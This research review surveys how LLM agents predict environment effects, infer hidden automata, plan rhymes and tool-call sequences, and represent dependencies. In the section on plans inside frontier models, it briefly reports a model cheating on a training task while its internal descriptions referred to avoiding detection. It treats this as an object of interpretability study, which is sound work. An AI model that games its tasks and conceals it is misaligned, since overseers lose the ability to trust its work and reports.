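More checks did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty. GPT-5 gained about two percentage points with two checks and half a point with fifty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and make its behaviour less like the behaviour in the simulator's training data.

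How much simulation these checks involve is also debatable. A checkout obviously places the order and ends the task. The useful part of the prediction is whether the chosen product satisfies the request, which is a judgement about the goal. A model trained only to grade purchases might have helped just as much.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the agent itself to predict the environment's responses before teaching it to act. They report a 15% gain on SciWorld after reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for success. However, the prediction training also gave the agent more text from the environment, so the gain might come from familiarity with the environment's language rather than knowledge of what actions do.

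### Does learning to predict improve acting?

Reward indicates which actions succeeded, but not what they did. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) offers some evidence that this limits what an agent learns. In its experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters acted in a text environment driven by a hidden counter with five values. Before the model had any training on the task, a linear probe could read the counter from its activations with 61% accuracy in short episodes, against 20% by chance. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's choices in the local part of the task, but neither added nor removed information about the counter.

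Zuo and colleagues tested whether training a model only in prediction makes it a better agent. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict single responses from terminals, search engines, websites and other environments, without calling any tools. They then tested it as an agent with no further training. Its score rose from 33% to 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64% to 68% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. It also rose from 54% to 65% on Claw-Eval, which covers everyday digital work of a kind absent from the prediction training.

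The model's reasoning text suggests how this might work. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before training, the model predicted that the server would settle the delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, and spent the rest of its time changing the routing. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, and it solved the problem by adding the list to the table of known recipients. Across Terminal-Bench, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, counting only the turns in which the model wrote out a prediction.

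These results could also have a more general explanation. Predicting an observation from a long history exercises careful reading and reasoning, as Zuo and colleagues themselves point out, and those skills help with almost any task. To rule this out, researchers would need to give a second model the same amount of training on equally long and difficult texts that don't describe the effects of actions.

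Using the same technology for practice provides even less evidence about what an agent knows. Zuo and colleagues also let agents practise inside separate simulators, including one that generated a fictional world for them to search. After this practice, an agent's score on a real web-search benchmark rose from 34% to 50%. But the simulator made all the predictions, so the gain doesn't show that the agent had learned to predict anything.

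### What the ablations show

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, provide the missing controls on a smaller scale. They train one model to act and predict at the same time, by minimising

L(θ) = L_act(θ) + λ L_pred(θ).

The first term makes rewarded actions more likely, and the second improves the model's predictions of the observation that followed each action. Both terms use the same runs and update the same parameters, and λ shrinks as the agent's rewards rise. When deployed, the trained agent writes its next action without first predicting outcomes.

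For the prediction term, Lu and colleagues use the loss 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared, instead of the standard cross-entropy, −log p. They do this because observations are full of product names and random identifiers that nobody could predict, and 1 − p gives such tokens much less weight. For a token with p = 0.01, the gradient with respect to the model's score for that token has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.01 under 1 − p. They also ignore every token that already has a probability above 0.2.

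The following success rates are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward and prediction | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| The same, with λ fixed at 1 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| The same, with cross-entropy | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| The same, with observations shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| The same, with random tokens as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |

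Shuffling keeps the text of the observations but breaks the link between each action and its result. It removed 5.7 of the 7.9 points gained on ALFWorld and 7.4 of the 8.0 gained on WebShop. Most of the improvement therefore depends on learning which action leads to which result, and familiarity with the environment's language explains only a small part. This is much better evidence than only comparing scores before and after training.

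Prediction can also hurt performance, as in the cross-entropy row, where the model did worse than with reward alone. Training a model to predict everything devotes part of the training to details that don't matter for its choices. The most successful agent stopped learning about a token once it assigned that token a probability of one in five, so it was not trained to be an accurate simulator. But cross-entropy can sometimes help. *ECHO* (2026) adds a cross-entropy loss on terminal output to reinforcement learning, and according to Zuo and colleagues this roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

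The prediction term helped most where the agent learned least from reward. Llama 3.2 3B rarely completed a purchase in WebShop, so it had almost no successes to learn from. Its success rate after training was 4.0% without the prediction term and 62.2% with it. Stronger models gained less. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, improved from 74.7% to 77.1% on WebShop. Lu and colleagues did not test complex work such as software engineering, so it is unclear how much the method would improve a leading agent.

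### Discovering a hidden automaton

All these models learned the effects of actions from thousands of recorded runs, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to discover them by experiment within a single task. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using deterministic finite automata, which are about the simplest environments with a hidden state.

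An automaton reads a word one letter at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the letter. It accepts the word if it finishes in one of its accepting states. Reading a letter is like taking an action, except that the only observation is whether the word was accepted at the end.

The agent could ask whether the hidden automaton accepts a particular word (a membership query) or propose a complete automaton (an equivalence query). The reply to a proposal was either confirmation or a counterexample, a word that only one of the two automata accepts. The researchers drew 80 random automata with two to nine states over the letters a and b. They allowed the agent twice as many queries as the better of two classical algorithms, L* and TTT, needed for the same automaton.

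Both algorithms identified every automaton, but the language models did well only on small ones. On automata with four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 15%. GPT-5.4 (with reasoning switched off), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B never identified an automaton with four or more states. With eight or nine states, none of the six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded more than 25% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at that size, it used about 46% more queries than TTT.

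### One round of L*

L* is based on the idea that two words lead to the same state if every possible continuation gives the same answer after both. Suppose the hidden automaton accepts exactly the words that contain at least one b. It has two states, "no b yet" and "b seen", and only the second is accepting.

L* starts by testing the empty word, written ε, and each one-letter word. The answers are no for ε and a, and yes for b. So far, a looks the same as ε, but b doesn't, so b must lead to a second state. L* therefore tests ba and bb next to find what happens after b.

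| Word | Accepted? | State |
|---|---|---|
| ε | no | 1 (start) |
| a | no | 1 |
| b | yes | 2 |
| ba | yes | 2 |
| bb | yes | 2 |

Every word in the table now matches one of the two states, which gives all the transitions. From state 1, a leads back to state 1 and b leads to state 2. From state 2, both letters lead to state 2. L* proposes this automaton, and the equivalence query confirms it. The process takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

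If the proposal had been wrong, the counterexample would have revealed at least one missing state, and L* would have extended its table and tried again. L* therefore needs at most one equivalence query per state. TTT works similarly but avoids redundant membership queries. The upper bound on L*'s queries grows linearly with the length of the longest counterexample, while TTT's grows only logarithmically. TTT has no advantage on an automaton this small, where it took nine queries.

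Gemini 3.1 Pro needed only three equivalence queries. It proposed that the automaton accepts nothing, then everything, then words containing b. Guessing like this works when the rule has a short description that a person might think of. Few random automata with nine states have one, which may be one reason success drops steeply. Over the whole test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used more equivalence queries on 92.5% of the automata than L* or TTT ever could.

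### Why the agents failed

To find the cause of each failure, Menaged and colleagues ran three other classical algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of examples, on the answers the agent had collected. If any of them could identify the automaton, the agent had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion; otherwise, it had asked the wrong questions. Every model failed in both ways, and the weaker ones failed mostly by asking poor questions.

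As the history grew, the agents also more often repeated questions or proposed automata that earlier answers had ruled out. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did this about 20% of the time.

The harness made the task harder than necessary. It kept the queries and answers but deleted the model's reasoning after every step, so the model had to rebuild its hypothesis from them each time, whereas L* keeps its table throughout. An agent that could write and run code might implement L* and solve every case. The results therefore show what these models could infer unaided from a list of answers. Stronger models have appeared since.

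### Accurate observations and a wrong state

A model in which the automaton accepts every word has a single state, so it stores no information about the letters it has read. Its accuracy on random ten-letter words is still 99.9%, because the automaton rejects only one of the 1,024 possible words, the one with no b.

In a terminal, too, a simulator can predict the next observation accurately while its hidden state is wrong, just as a model gave nearly perfect street directions despite having an incoherent map of Manhattan. If an agent rarely returns to a file it has deleted, a simulator that ignores deletions will seldom make a visible mistake. An equivalence query would expose the error, but agents can't make one in real environments. They have to think of a revealing test themselves, such as trying to open the deleted file.

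Average accuracy also doesn't show which errors matter. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, used language-model simulators to make decisions in 31 environments, and found that success depended mainly on a few key steps and much less on the length of the task. A simulator that is wrong at only one step in a hundred is of little use if the task depends on that step. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* proposes testing models with several kinds of question about the whole environment, including what would have followed from events that did not happen, instead of scoring them only on what the agent observed.

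### Simulating on request and simulating while acting

The model that reached 99.9% accuracy in ALFWorld was trained to make these predictions, so its result shows what a small language model can learn but not what an agent without that training knows. General-purpose models can also predict effects fairly well when asked. The benchmark by Zuo and colleagues uses a language model to compare predictions with the real observations and score them out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, and the larger of the two specially trained Qwen models scored 58.7.

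But an agent that predicts correctly may not use its predictions when it acts. The imagined agent answered every question about the door correctly and still pushed against it without the key. Even agents given a simulator as a tool often fail to use it well. The ability to simulate is therefore not evidence that an agent simulates when it acts.

Lu and colleagues' training linked actions to results and improved their agents' choices, but the agents never write a prediction before acting. The network might use knowledge of effects internally when it chooses, or learning to predict might only have improved how it interprets each observation. Distinguishing these possibilities would take patching or steering, since success rates can't do it.

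Predictions in an agent's reasoning text are more direct evidence. In the mail-server task, the agent made a wrong prediction before the wrong repair and a correct one before the right repair. But this is a single example, and a model can also write a prediction to accompany an action it would have chosen anyway. If someone replaced the correct prediction with the false one and the model then went back to changing the routing, that would show that the prediction influenced its choice of repair.

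## Sub-goals and plans

An agent that correctly predicts the effect of each action can still fail when the goal is many steps away, because some actions help only later. For example, on the small grid, fetching the key takes the agent further from the goal.

An agent might fetch a key because a locked door blocks every route to its goal, or because it picks up any key it sees. Removing the door distinguishes the two explanations, because only an agent that picks up every key would still go out of its way to get it.

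An agent has a plan if its activations represent a later step, such as going through the door, and this representation influences the steps before it. Otherwise, the agent is only choosing one step at a time. Suppose an agent looks up each move in a table with one entry for each of the 16 states it can reach. It will fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal, although no entry covers more than one move. The table fixes the route, so anyone who knew the agent's first position could predict all of it. Predicting the route therefore doesn't show that an agent has a plan. Researchers also have to change the representation of the later step and check whether the earlier steps change to match.

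### Keys with and without a door

Arghal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b about 100 times on each of several kinds of grid with a key. The model could see the whole grid, and the prompt defined the letters for the key and the door.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door blocks the way to the goal | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Door removed | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
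| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | n/a |

The drop in key pickups from 100% to 17% in runs without a door shows that the door affects whether the agent goes for the key. However, the agent could produce the same drop by following the rule "if there is a D on the grid, fetch the K", without working out what the door blocks. A grid with a door that is not on any route to the goal would test this, because only an agent following the rule would go for the key.

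Judging by the 17%, the key itself also seems to attract the agents to some extent. Among the moves that were not optimal on these grids, 75% went towards the key. About half of all random moves would do so. A single detour also adds several such moves, so the 75% is partly the same evidence as the 17%. Some keys may also have been on or next to a shortest route. Arghal and colleagues ran a control without the key only for the grids with two routes.

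On those grids, taking the key does not lengthen the route, so even an agent that understood keys perfectly could use one to choose between equally short routes. The 67.3% is therefore not evidence that the agent misunderstands keys. It is well above an even split, but the agent may have preferred some of those routes anyway. The rate at which the agent crossed the same cell in the control runs, when it was empty, could settle this. Arghal and colleagues instead report that the cells visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Two runs without a key might overlap just as little, since each can take either route. The lower success rate with the key is a difference of about four runs in 100, which could easily be chance.

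Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Their suggestion fits the results better than either explanation alone. The agent applies the rule that the door needs a key, but it is still somewhat drawn to keys when it doesn't need one. Calling the key "a stone that opens the wall" would test this, because it should weaken the association but leave the rule unchanged.

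### Decoding ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations encode its upcoming moves. On grids without keys, they recorded activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, just before the first move. They trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the first ten moves and tested it on another 300.

The decoder predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted them one at a time, it could base later predictions on earlier ones. After predicting RIGHT twice, for example, it might predict RIGHT again because agents often move in straight lines. It could then produce a sensible route from activations that encoded only the first move.

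The best decoder had two layers. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. The later activations also gave better predictions of the first two, three and four moves. The earlier activations did better for sequences of five or more moves, but the decoder using them got the first five moves all correct in only 7.3% of runs, the first six in 5.0% and the first seven in 3.8%.

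Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a rough long-term plan to the choice of the next move. The evidence for the long-term plan is thin, since 7.3% of 300 runs is only about 22 runs. The higher accuracy after reasoning is also unsurprising, because the model has usually settled on its move by then. (*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that models can encode a decision to call a tool even before their visible reasoning.)

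Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but this is a poor baseline because routes are not random. Suppose an agent starts equally often in each direction and repeats its previous move 70% of the time. A decoder that always predicted "RIGHT" five times would then be correct in 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6% of runs, even if it had to predict all the moves at once. In the actual results, when the first five moves were correct, the sixth was also correct 68% of the time, so many of the successes may have come from easy routes.

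The decoder might also work out a route from information about the grid. Arghal and colleagues argue that a larger decoder would then have done better, but their four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones. This is weak evidence against the possibility, because a larger decoder can also do worse when trained on only 3,000 runs.

Even a perfect decoder would not show that the agent followed a plan. The agent chose each move in a separate call and reasoned afresh each time, so it could make the predicted fifth move without following a plan, because the walls and the goal had not changed. The patching experiments on these grids changed the position of the agent or the goal, not the decoded plan. Okcu and colleagues steered the same model towards a particular action, but succeeded no more often than with a random direction.

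### Sub-goals learned from unlabelled behaviour

Better evidence that a network can use sub-goals comes from networks that predict actions instead of language. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order. Some agents moved on a grid, while others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or descriptions of the goals.

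On the grid, a linear probe could predict which sub-goal the agent was pursuing, and its predictions became more accurate as the agent got further along its route. This improvement shows that the network infers sub-goals from past moves, but not that these inferred sub-goals influence the moves it produces.

To test that influence, the researchers trained a controller for each sub-goal. It changes the activations e at one layer to

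e′ = e + Ue,

where U is a matrix specific to that sub-goal. Ordinary steering always adds the same direction, but this change depends on the current activations and can adapt as the agent moves. The original network stayed fixed.

The researchers then switched the controllers on one after another. The networks pursued the sub-goals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in training, with a high success rate. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the probe could read the sub-goal well up to the last layer. Later layers probably turn the sub-goal into a particular movement, so changing the sub-goal there comes too late.

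The controllers learned from labelled examples, so some of the skill may come from them rather than the network. Training them on a network with random weights would show how much. The researchers also chose the order of the sub-goals, so the result is evidence of reusable sub-goals but not of planning.

In a second experiment, another network learned without labels to produce controllers and switch between them. During training, it could use the whole recording, including later steps. Each controller it learned stayed on for many steps and led to a meaningful sub-goal. With reinforcement learning, the agent could then choose between sub-goals instead of single moves, and it solved tasks where ordinary fine-tuning had failed because the agent was rewarded only for completing the whole sequence.

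### Writing towards a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning in language models. The last word of the second line must rhyme with the first line, and the words before it should lead up to the rhyme. The model writes the line in a single response, so the activations from the first line remain available throughout.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

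When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead. The earlier words in the line changed too, because "like a starving" no longer fitted. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Suppression is better evidence than insertion because it removes something the model had produced itself. Insertion shows that the model can write towards a word, but not that it normally does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

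Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this kind of evidence to define two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later word. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

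Researchers tested the Qwen3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the later word made "an" less likely. Strengthening them corrected many failures, whereas strengthening random features did not help.

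The same models planned much less in couplets. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the rhyme made it no easier to reach than the words they had written without steering did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line already favoured that rhyme. They also steered the models towards other rhymes, which changed Gemma 2 9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", for example. Both studies include Qwen3 models, so the disagreement probably comes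 partly from their methods.

However, a model can prepare for a rhyme without storing a plan. In most of these models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. Changing the activations at that word is similar to changing the word in the prompt. A model that attended to the word again each time it generated a new one would respond to steering in the same way.

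Planning may also vary within a single model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no plan, because the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. When writing short programs, the model only sometimes seemed to plan. In one program that sorted pairs by their second element, a feature for the later "1" in `x[1]` was active at the word "sorted". Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket early, and the program failed its test.

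This example is closer to an agent's work than poetry is. But in two of the three examples that Nainani and colleagues describe in detail, the earliest such feature was in the first layer, where the network has combined little information from different words. That feature may reflect an association between "sorted" and "1" instead of a decision about how to write the program.

### Prediction without a plan

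Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a weaker standard of evidence in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on activations from the prompt to predict features of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, and the answer the model would choose after an explanation. The probes did clearly better than chance, even on prompts from other datasets, and the probes' estimates of response length were much more accurate than the models' own. Dong and colleagues call this planning, but leave open whether the information the probes detected influences the response.

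The rival explanation is that the prompt makes the response predictable. In these experiments, the models always output the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the response. A request to explain why oceans matter usually gets a longer answer than a request for the capital of France. A probe can learn this difference from the activations even if the model never plans the length in advance. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan even though its future output is easy to predict. A predictor that used only the text of the prompt would be a better baseline than chance.

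Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result directly. They reproduced the successful probe for Llama 3 8B, then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and usually the original animal did not change. The information the probe found at that token therefore seldom determined which animal appeared. The model may have relied on other tokens in the prompt, or selected the animal only when it reached that point in the story.

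Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap in couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a linear probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word, on average about eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, probes did no better than word frequencies alone at predicting a word that far ahead, so the result depends on something specific to rhyming.

They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its responses, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched, but they did when the researchers replaced the activations at the rhyme word instead. These two models therefore use the information at the rhyme word directly while writing and make little use of the copy of it at the line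 break. In Gemma, five attention heads (separate units within the attention parts of its layers) carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break.

This is the strongest evidence for the rival explanation, because the same probe succeeded in models that used the information and in models that did not, but it doesn't rule out plans elsewhere in the network. An intervention can also fail because it changes the wrong feature. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that reasoning models represent their own future behaviour separately from behaviour they detect in text, and that the representation of future behaviour is a better target for steering.

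### Plans inside frontier models

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote it. In a case closer to an agent's plan, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions referred to ways of avoiding detection.

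These descriptions, like a probe's predictions, do not show whether the model acts on the information. Anthropic warns that they can also be wrong and sometimes include details that never appeared in the text. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them with other methods.

The second copy could allow a direct test. Researchers could delete the reference to avoiding detection from a description, reconstruct the activation from the edited text, and put the reconstructed activation back into the model. If the agent still cheated but stopped hiding it, and an unrelated edit made no difference, that would be good evidence that the agent had been acting on a plan to avoid detection.

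## Preconditions, dependencies and constraints

A plan works only if its steps follow a sequence the task allows. When an agent uses tools, many preconditions concern information rather than objects such as a key. For example, the agent can't cancel an order until an earlier call has returned the order number. Other constraints are rules that forbid some actions even if the tools would accept them.

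### The dependency graph of a trajectory

Sun and Kazakov describe a trajectory as a graph of its tool calls. The graph has an edge from call i to a later call j if the output of i supplies an argument of j. Suppose a customer gives an email address and asks a shop's agent to cancel an order:

| Call | Argument | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `find_user` | mei@example.com | mei_1042 |
| 2. `get_user` | mei_1042 | Mei, one order: W5571 |
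| 3. `cancel_order` | W5571 | cancelled |

Call 2 uses the user ID from call 1, and call 3 uses the order number from call 2, so there is a direct edge from call 1 to call 2 and another from call 2 to call 3. Nothing in call 1's output reappears in call 3, but call 3 still depends on call 1 through call 2, so the edge from call 1 to call 3 is indirect.

Sun and Kazakov label an edge automatically when at least four characters of one call's output reappear exactly in a later call's arguments. This rule sometimes matches by accident, for example when both texts contain the field name "order_id".

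The researchers ran Qwen3-32B as the agent on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent made at least two calls in 105 trajectories, which gave 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 of them with an edge. For each call, the researchers took the activations at the token just after it and averaged them over seven layers. A logistic probe used the averages for both calls to predict whether the pair had an edge. It reached an AUROC of 0.869 on trajectories it was not trained on.

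This reading comes after the agent has written the second call, so the probe tests whether the model represents a dependency between two calls it has already made, not whether it predicted that the second would need the first.

### How much the activations add

Retail tasks tend to follow the same routine of finding the user, looking up an order and changing it. A classifier given only the positions of two calls in the sequence can therefore predict many edges correctly. Sun and Kazakov compared the probe with several such classifiers.

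| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Activations, with random labels (average of 500 trials) | 0.491 |
| Position in the sequence | 0.792 |
| Position and activations of an untrained network | 0.738 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |

None of the 500 trials with random labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.565, so memorisation can't explain the result. Adding the trained network's activations to position as a predictor raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.869, while adding an untrained network's activations lowered it, so training made the dependencies easier to read. The trained network's activations also did better than tool names and overlapping text, but only by about 0.04. A larger, non-linear probe did no better than the linear one.

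Sun and Kazakov treat the score for overlapping text as the highest score possible from the wording alone, but the highest possible score is 1. Their labels come from matching text, so a program that applied the same matching rule would make no mistakes. The probe shows that the model collects information about dependencies in the tokens after its calls, but not that it infers anything the text doesn't already determine.

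Sun and Kazakov also tested a stricter labeling rule, which counted an edge only when a complete ID from one output became an ID argument of a later call. This removed accidental matches. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.947 and the position baseline's fell to 0.658, so the probe's lead grew from 0.077 to 0.289. The strict rule found 312 edges, compared with 414 under the original rule. The main analysis reports only 286 edges for the same 1,129 pairs, and Sun and Kazakov do not explain the difference.

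### Changing values and changing structure

A probe might respond to particular IDs or to the pattern of dependencies. To distinguish these possibilities, Sun and Kazakov changed one tool output halfway through each task and let the agent continue. When they altered an ID, the decoded graph remained about as close to the task's reference graph as before. But only 32 of the 120 alterations affected an ID that a later call needed, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

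When Sun and Kazakov replaced the output with an empty result, the decoded graph changed in 53% of trajectories. They base their case on the contrast between the size of this effect, 0.87 standard deviations, and the 0.06 for altered IDs, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.06 is for the distance between the decoded graph and the reference graph, and the empty result had no effect on that distance either. The 0.87 is for the distance between the graphs decoded before and after the change. An agent that receives an empty result may also make different calls, which would by themselves change the decoded graph.

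A second experiment is more convincing because it replayed fixed sequences of calls, so the agent couldn't change its plan. In 185 replays from ComplexFuncBench, another set of tool-use tasks, changing a value had an effect of 0.02, while replacing a result with an empty one had an effect of 0.70. This suggests that the probe depends much more on whether the earlier call supplied anything usable than on the exact value. But an empty result also changes the text much more than a different ID does, and Sun and Kazakov did not test a value change of similar size.

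### Indirect edges and other tasks

The probe for indirect edges reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.869 for direct edges. Sun and Kazakov warn that the negative cases are easier for indirect edges, and it would be surprising if a model represented remote dependencies better than immediate ones. For instance, two neighbouring calls can never have a link that runs only through a third call, so the probe can reject all such pairs. Position alone reached 0.823 on this task, 0.163 below the activations. That gap is about twice the one for direct edges, but position may not capture everything that makes the negatives easy.

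The result for indirect edges also held in other settings. With Llama-3.3-70B, the probe beat position by 0.134 on the retail tasks. With Qwen3-32B, it beat position by 0.161 on ToolHop, where each answer requires a chain of tools, and by 0.060 on ComplexFuncBench, where the order of the calls is a better guide to their dependencies. The advantage disappeared on TaskBench, where the model writes its whole plan in one reply and position alone scored 0.891. TaskBench comes with its own dependency graphs, and the probe reached 0.894 on their direct edges, so its success doesn't depend on the text-matching rule.

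To turn the probe's scores into a graph, a researcher must set a threshold above which a pair of calls counts as an edge. If the graph links call 1 to call 2 and call 2 to call 3, a full map of direct and indirect dependencies would also link call 1 to call 3. The decoded graphs contained this third link in only 30.7% of such cases, compared with the 42.9% expected if the predictions had been independent. A graph of direct edges doesn't need the third link, as the retail example shows, so the low figure is not evidence of mistakes about direct edges. But a researcher could not rely on the decoded graph to find everything a call depended on.

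An edge here also means only that one call reuses a value from another. Suppose an agent issues a refund because it looked up a shop's returns policy and found that the shop accepts opened boxes. The refund depends on the policy, but if the refund call's arguments contain nothing from the policy's text, the graph has no edge between the two calls. The graph also has no edge if the agent counts the items in an order and passes the total to another call. Many of the preconditions that matter most in practice are of this kind, and the probe has not been shown to detect them.

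### The next call does not move

Sun and Kazakov used activation patching to test whether the model depends on this information. They found 80 pairs of trajectories that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one edge. They copied the activations at the earlier call of that edge from one trajectory into the other, one layer at a time.

The patch moved the probe's output towards the graph of the trajectory that supplied the activations, by up to 0.016 at layer 57. Some movement was inevitable, because the patched activations feed directly into the probe. The researchers therefore also probed the later call, which they had not patched. Patching layer 57 moved that reading by 0.008 in the expected direction, but patching layer 41 moved it by 0.011 in the opposite direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, the later reading moved by up to 0.084. A control patch at the embedding layer moved it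 by almost as much, though with a wide margin of error.

The patch never switched the agent's next tool call to the one in the other trajectory in either model. This is unsurprising because the patch changed the probe's output so little. The original text also remained in the context, where later tokens could still attend to it. The experiment gives no evidence that the agent uses the decoded dependencies, but it is too weak to show that the agent ignores them.

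Qwen3-32B's results are another reason for caution. It completed only 12.5% of the retail tasks, so an agent can have a decodable dependency graph and still fail most of the time. The probe predicted task failure from the first two calls no better than position did (0.616 against 0.653).

### Dependencies between reasoning steps

A chain of reasoning has dependencies too, because each conclusion rests on earlier statements. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies these dependencies as directed acyclic graphs, which are graphs whose arrows never form a loop. Its main dataset, ProofWriter, contains puzzles like this: Anne is kind, kind people are green, and green people are big, so is Anne big? The proof goes through the intermediate conclusion that Anne is green, so "Anne is kind" and "Anne is big" are two steps apart, with no direct edge between them.

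The researchers gave a model the facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, but not the rest of the proof. Linear probes on the activations for these statements predicted each statement's depth in the proof, the distance between two statements, and whether a direct edge connected them. This is a stricter test than the one for tool calls, because the model has to infer how the statements are related.

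The probes worked best in the middle layers and did better on larger models. They did much worse without the facts and rules, or with word counts in place of activations, and failed almost completely with shuffled labels. A probe could still predict depth partly by detecting repetition, because a premise appears word for word in the puzzle and a derived conclusion usually doesn't.

Zhong and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B while it reasoned, adjusting its activations so that the probes' predictions came closer to the correct graph. They tested this on 121 puzzles the model had previously got wrong, with three attempts at each. Correct answers rose from 47 of 363 without steering to 63 with one adjustment and 73 with three. Steering made almost no difference on puzzles the model had previously got right.

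Here, unlike with tool calls, changing the activations changed the outcome. But the two experiments differ in several ways. Zhong and colleagues adjusted many tokens at once and chose each adjustment to have the greatest effect on the probes, while Sun and Kazakov copied activations at a single call. Zhong and colleagues' adjustments also used the correct proof, so they may have worked as a hint. And because the main comparison is with no steering, some of the gain could come from any small disturbance that redirects a failing line of reasoning.

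### Physical limits, rules and prohibitions

The constraints on an agent come from several sources, which affects how the agent can learn them.

An agent that runs into a physical limit, such as a wall, can see that it has not moved, but a task rule may exist only in a document. If a shop requires a manager's approval for large refunds but its refund tool accepts any amount, an unapproved refund succeeds and the tool's output does not show the violation. The person who set the task can usually withdraw their own prohibitions, such as "do not email my supplier", but often cannot waive the organisation's rules.

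An agent often can't learn rules and prohibitions by trial and error, because breaking them may have no visible effect. It has to get them from text or training.

### Looking for a rule in the activations

There is much less evidence that models encode constraints internally than that they encode states. Even for physical constraints, the probes that located the agent and the goal on a grid missed many of the walls. The main experiments on rules and prohibitions used small models that wrote a single reply, not agents working through a task.

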